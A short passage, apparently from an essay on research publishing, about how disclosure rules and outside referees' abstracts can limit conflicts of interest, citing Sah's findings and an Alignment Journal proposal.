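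A disclosure rule can prevent some conflicts of interest. Sah reports that advisers who expect to have to disclose a conflict are more likely to avoid it, so that they can say they have none. This works only if they know about the rule when they decide whether to take the money. If a forum first asks about funding when an author submits a post, it is too late to prevent a conflict for that post, though the question may affect what she accepts before the next one.

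When a conflict of interest can't be removed, someone who doesn't share it can check the work. The Alignment Journal plans to publish a referee's abstract on the same page as the paper, which would give readers a second opinion without requiring them to work out how much to discount the author's claims. The referee would have to come from outside the author's circle, since the economists in the survey were most forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty.
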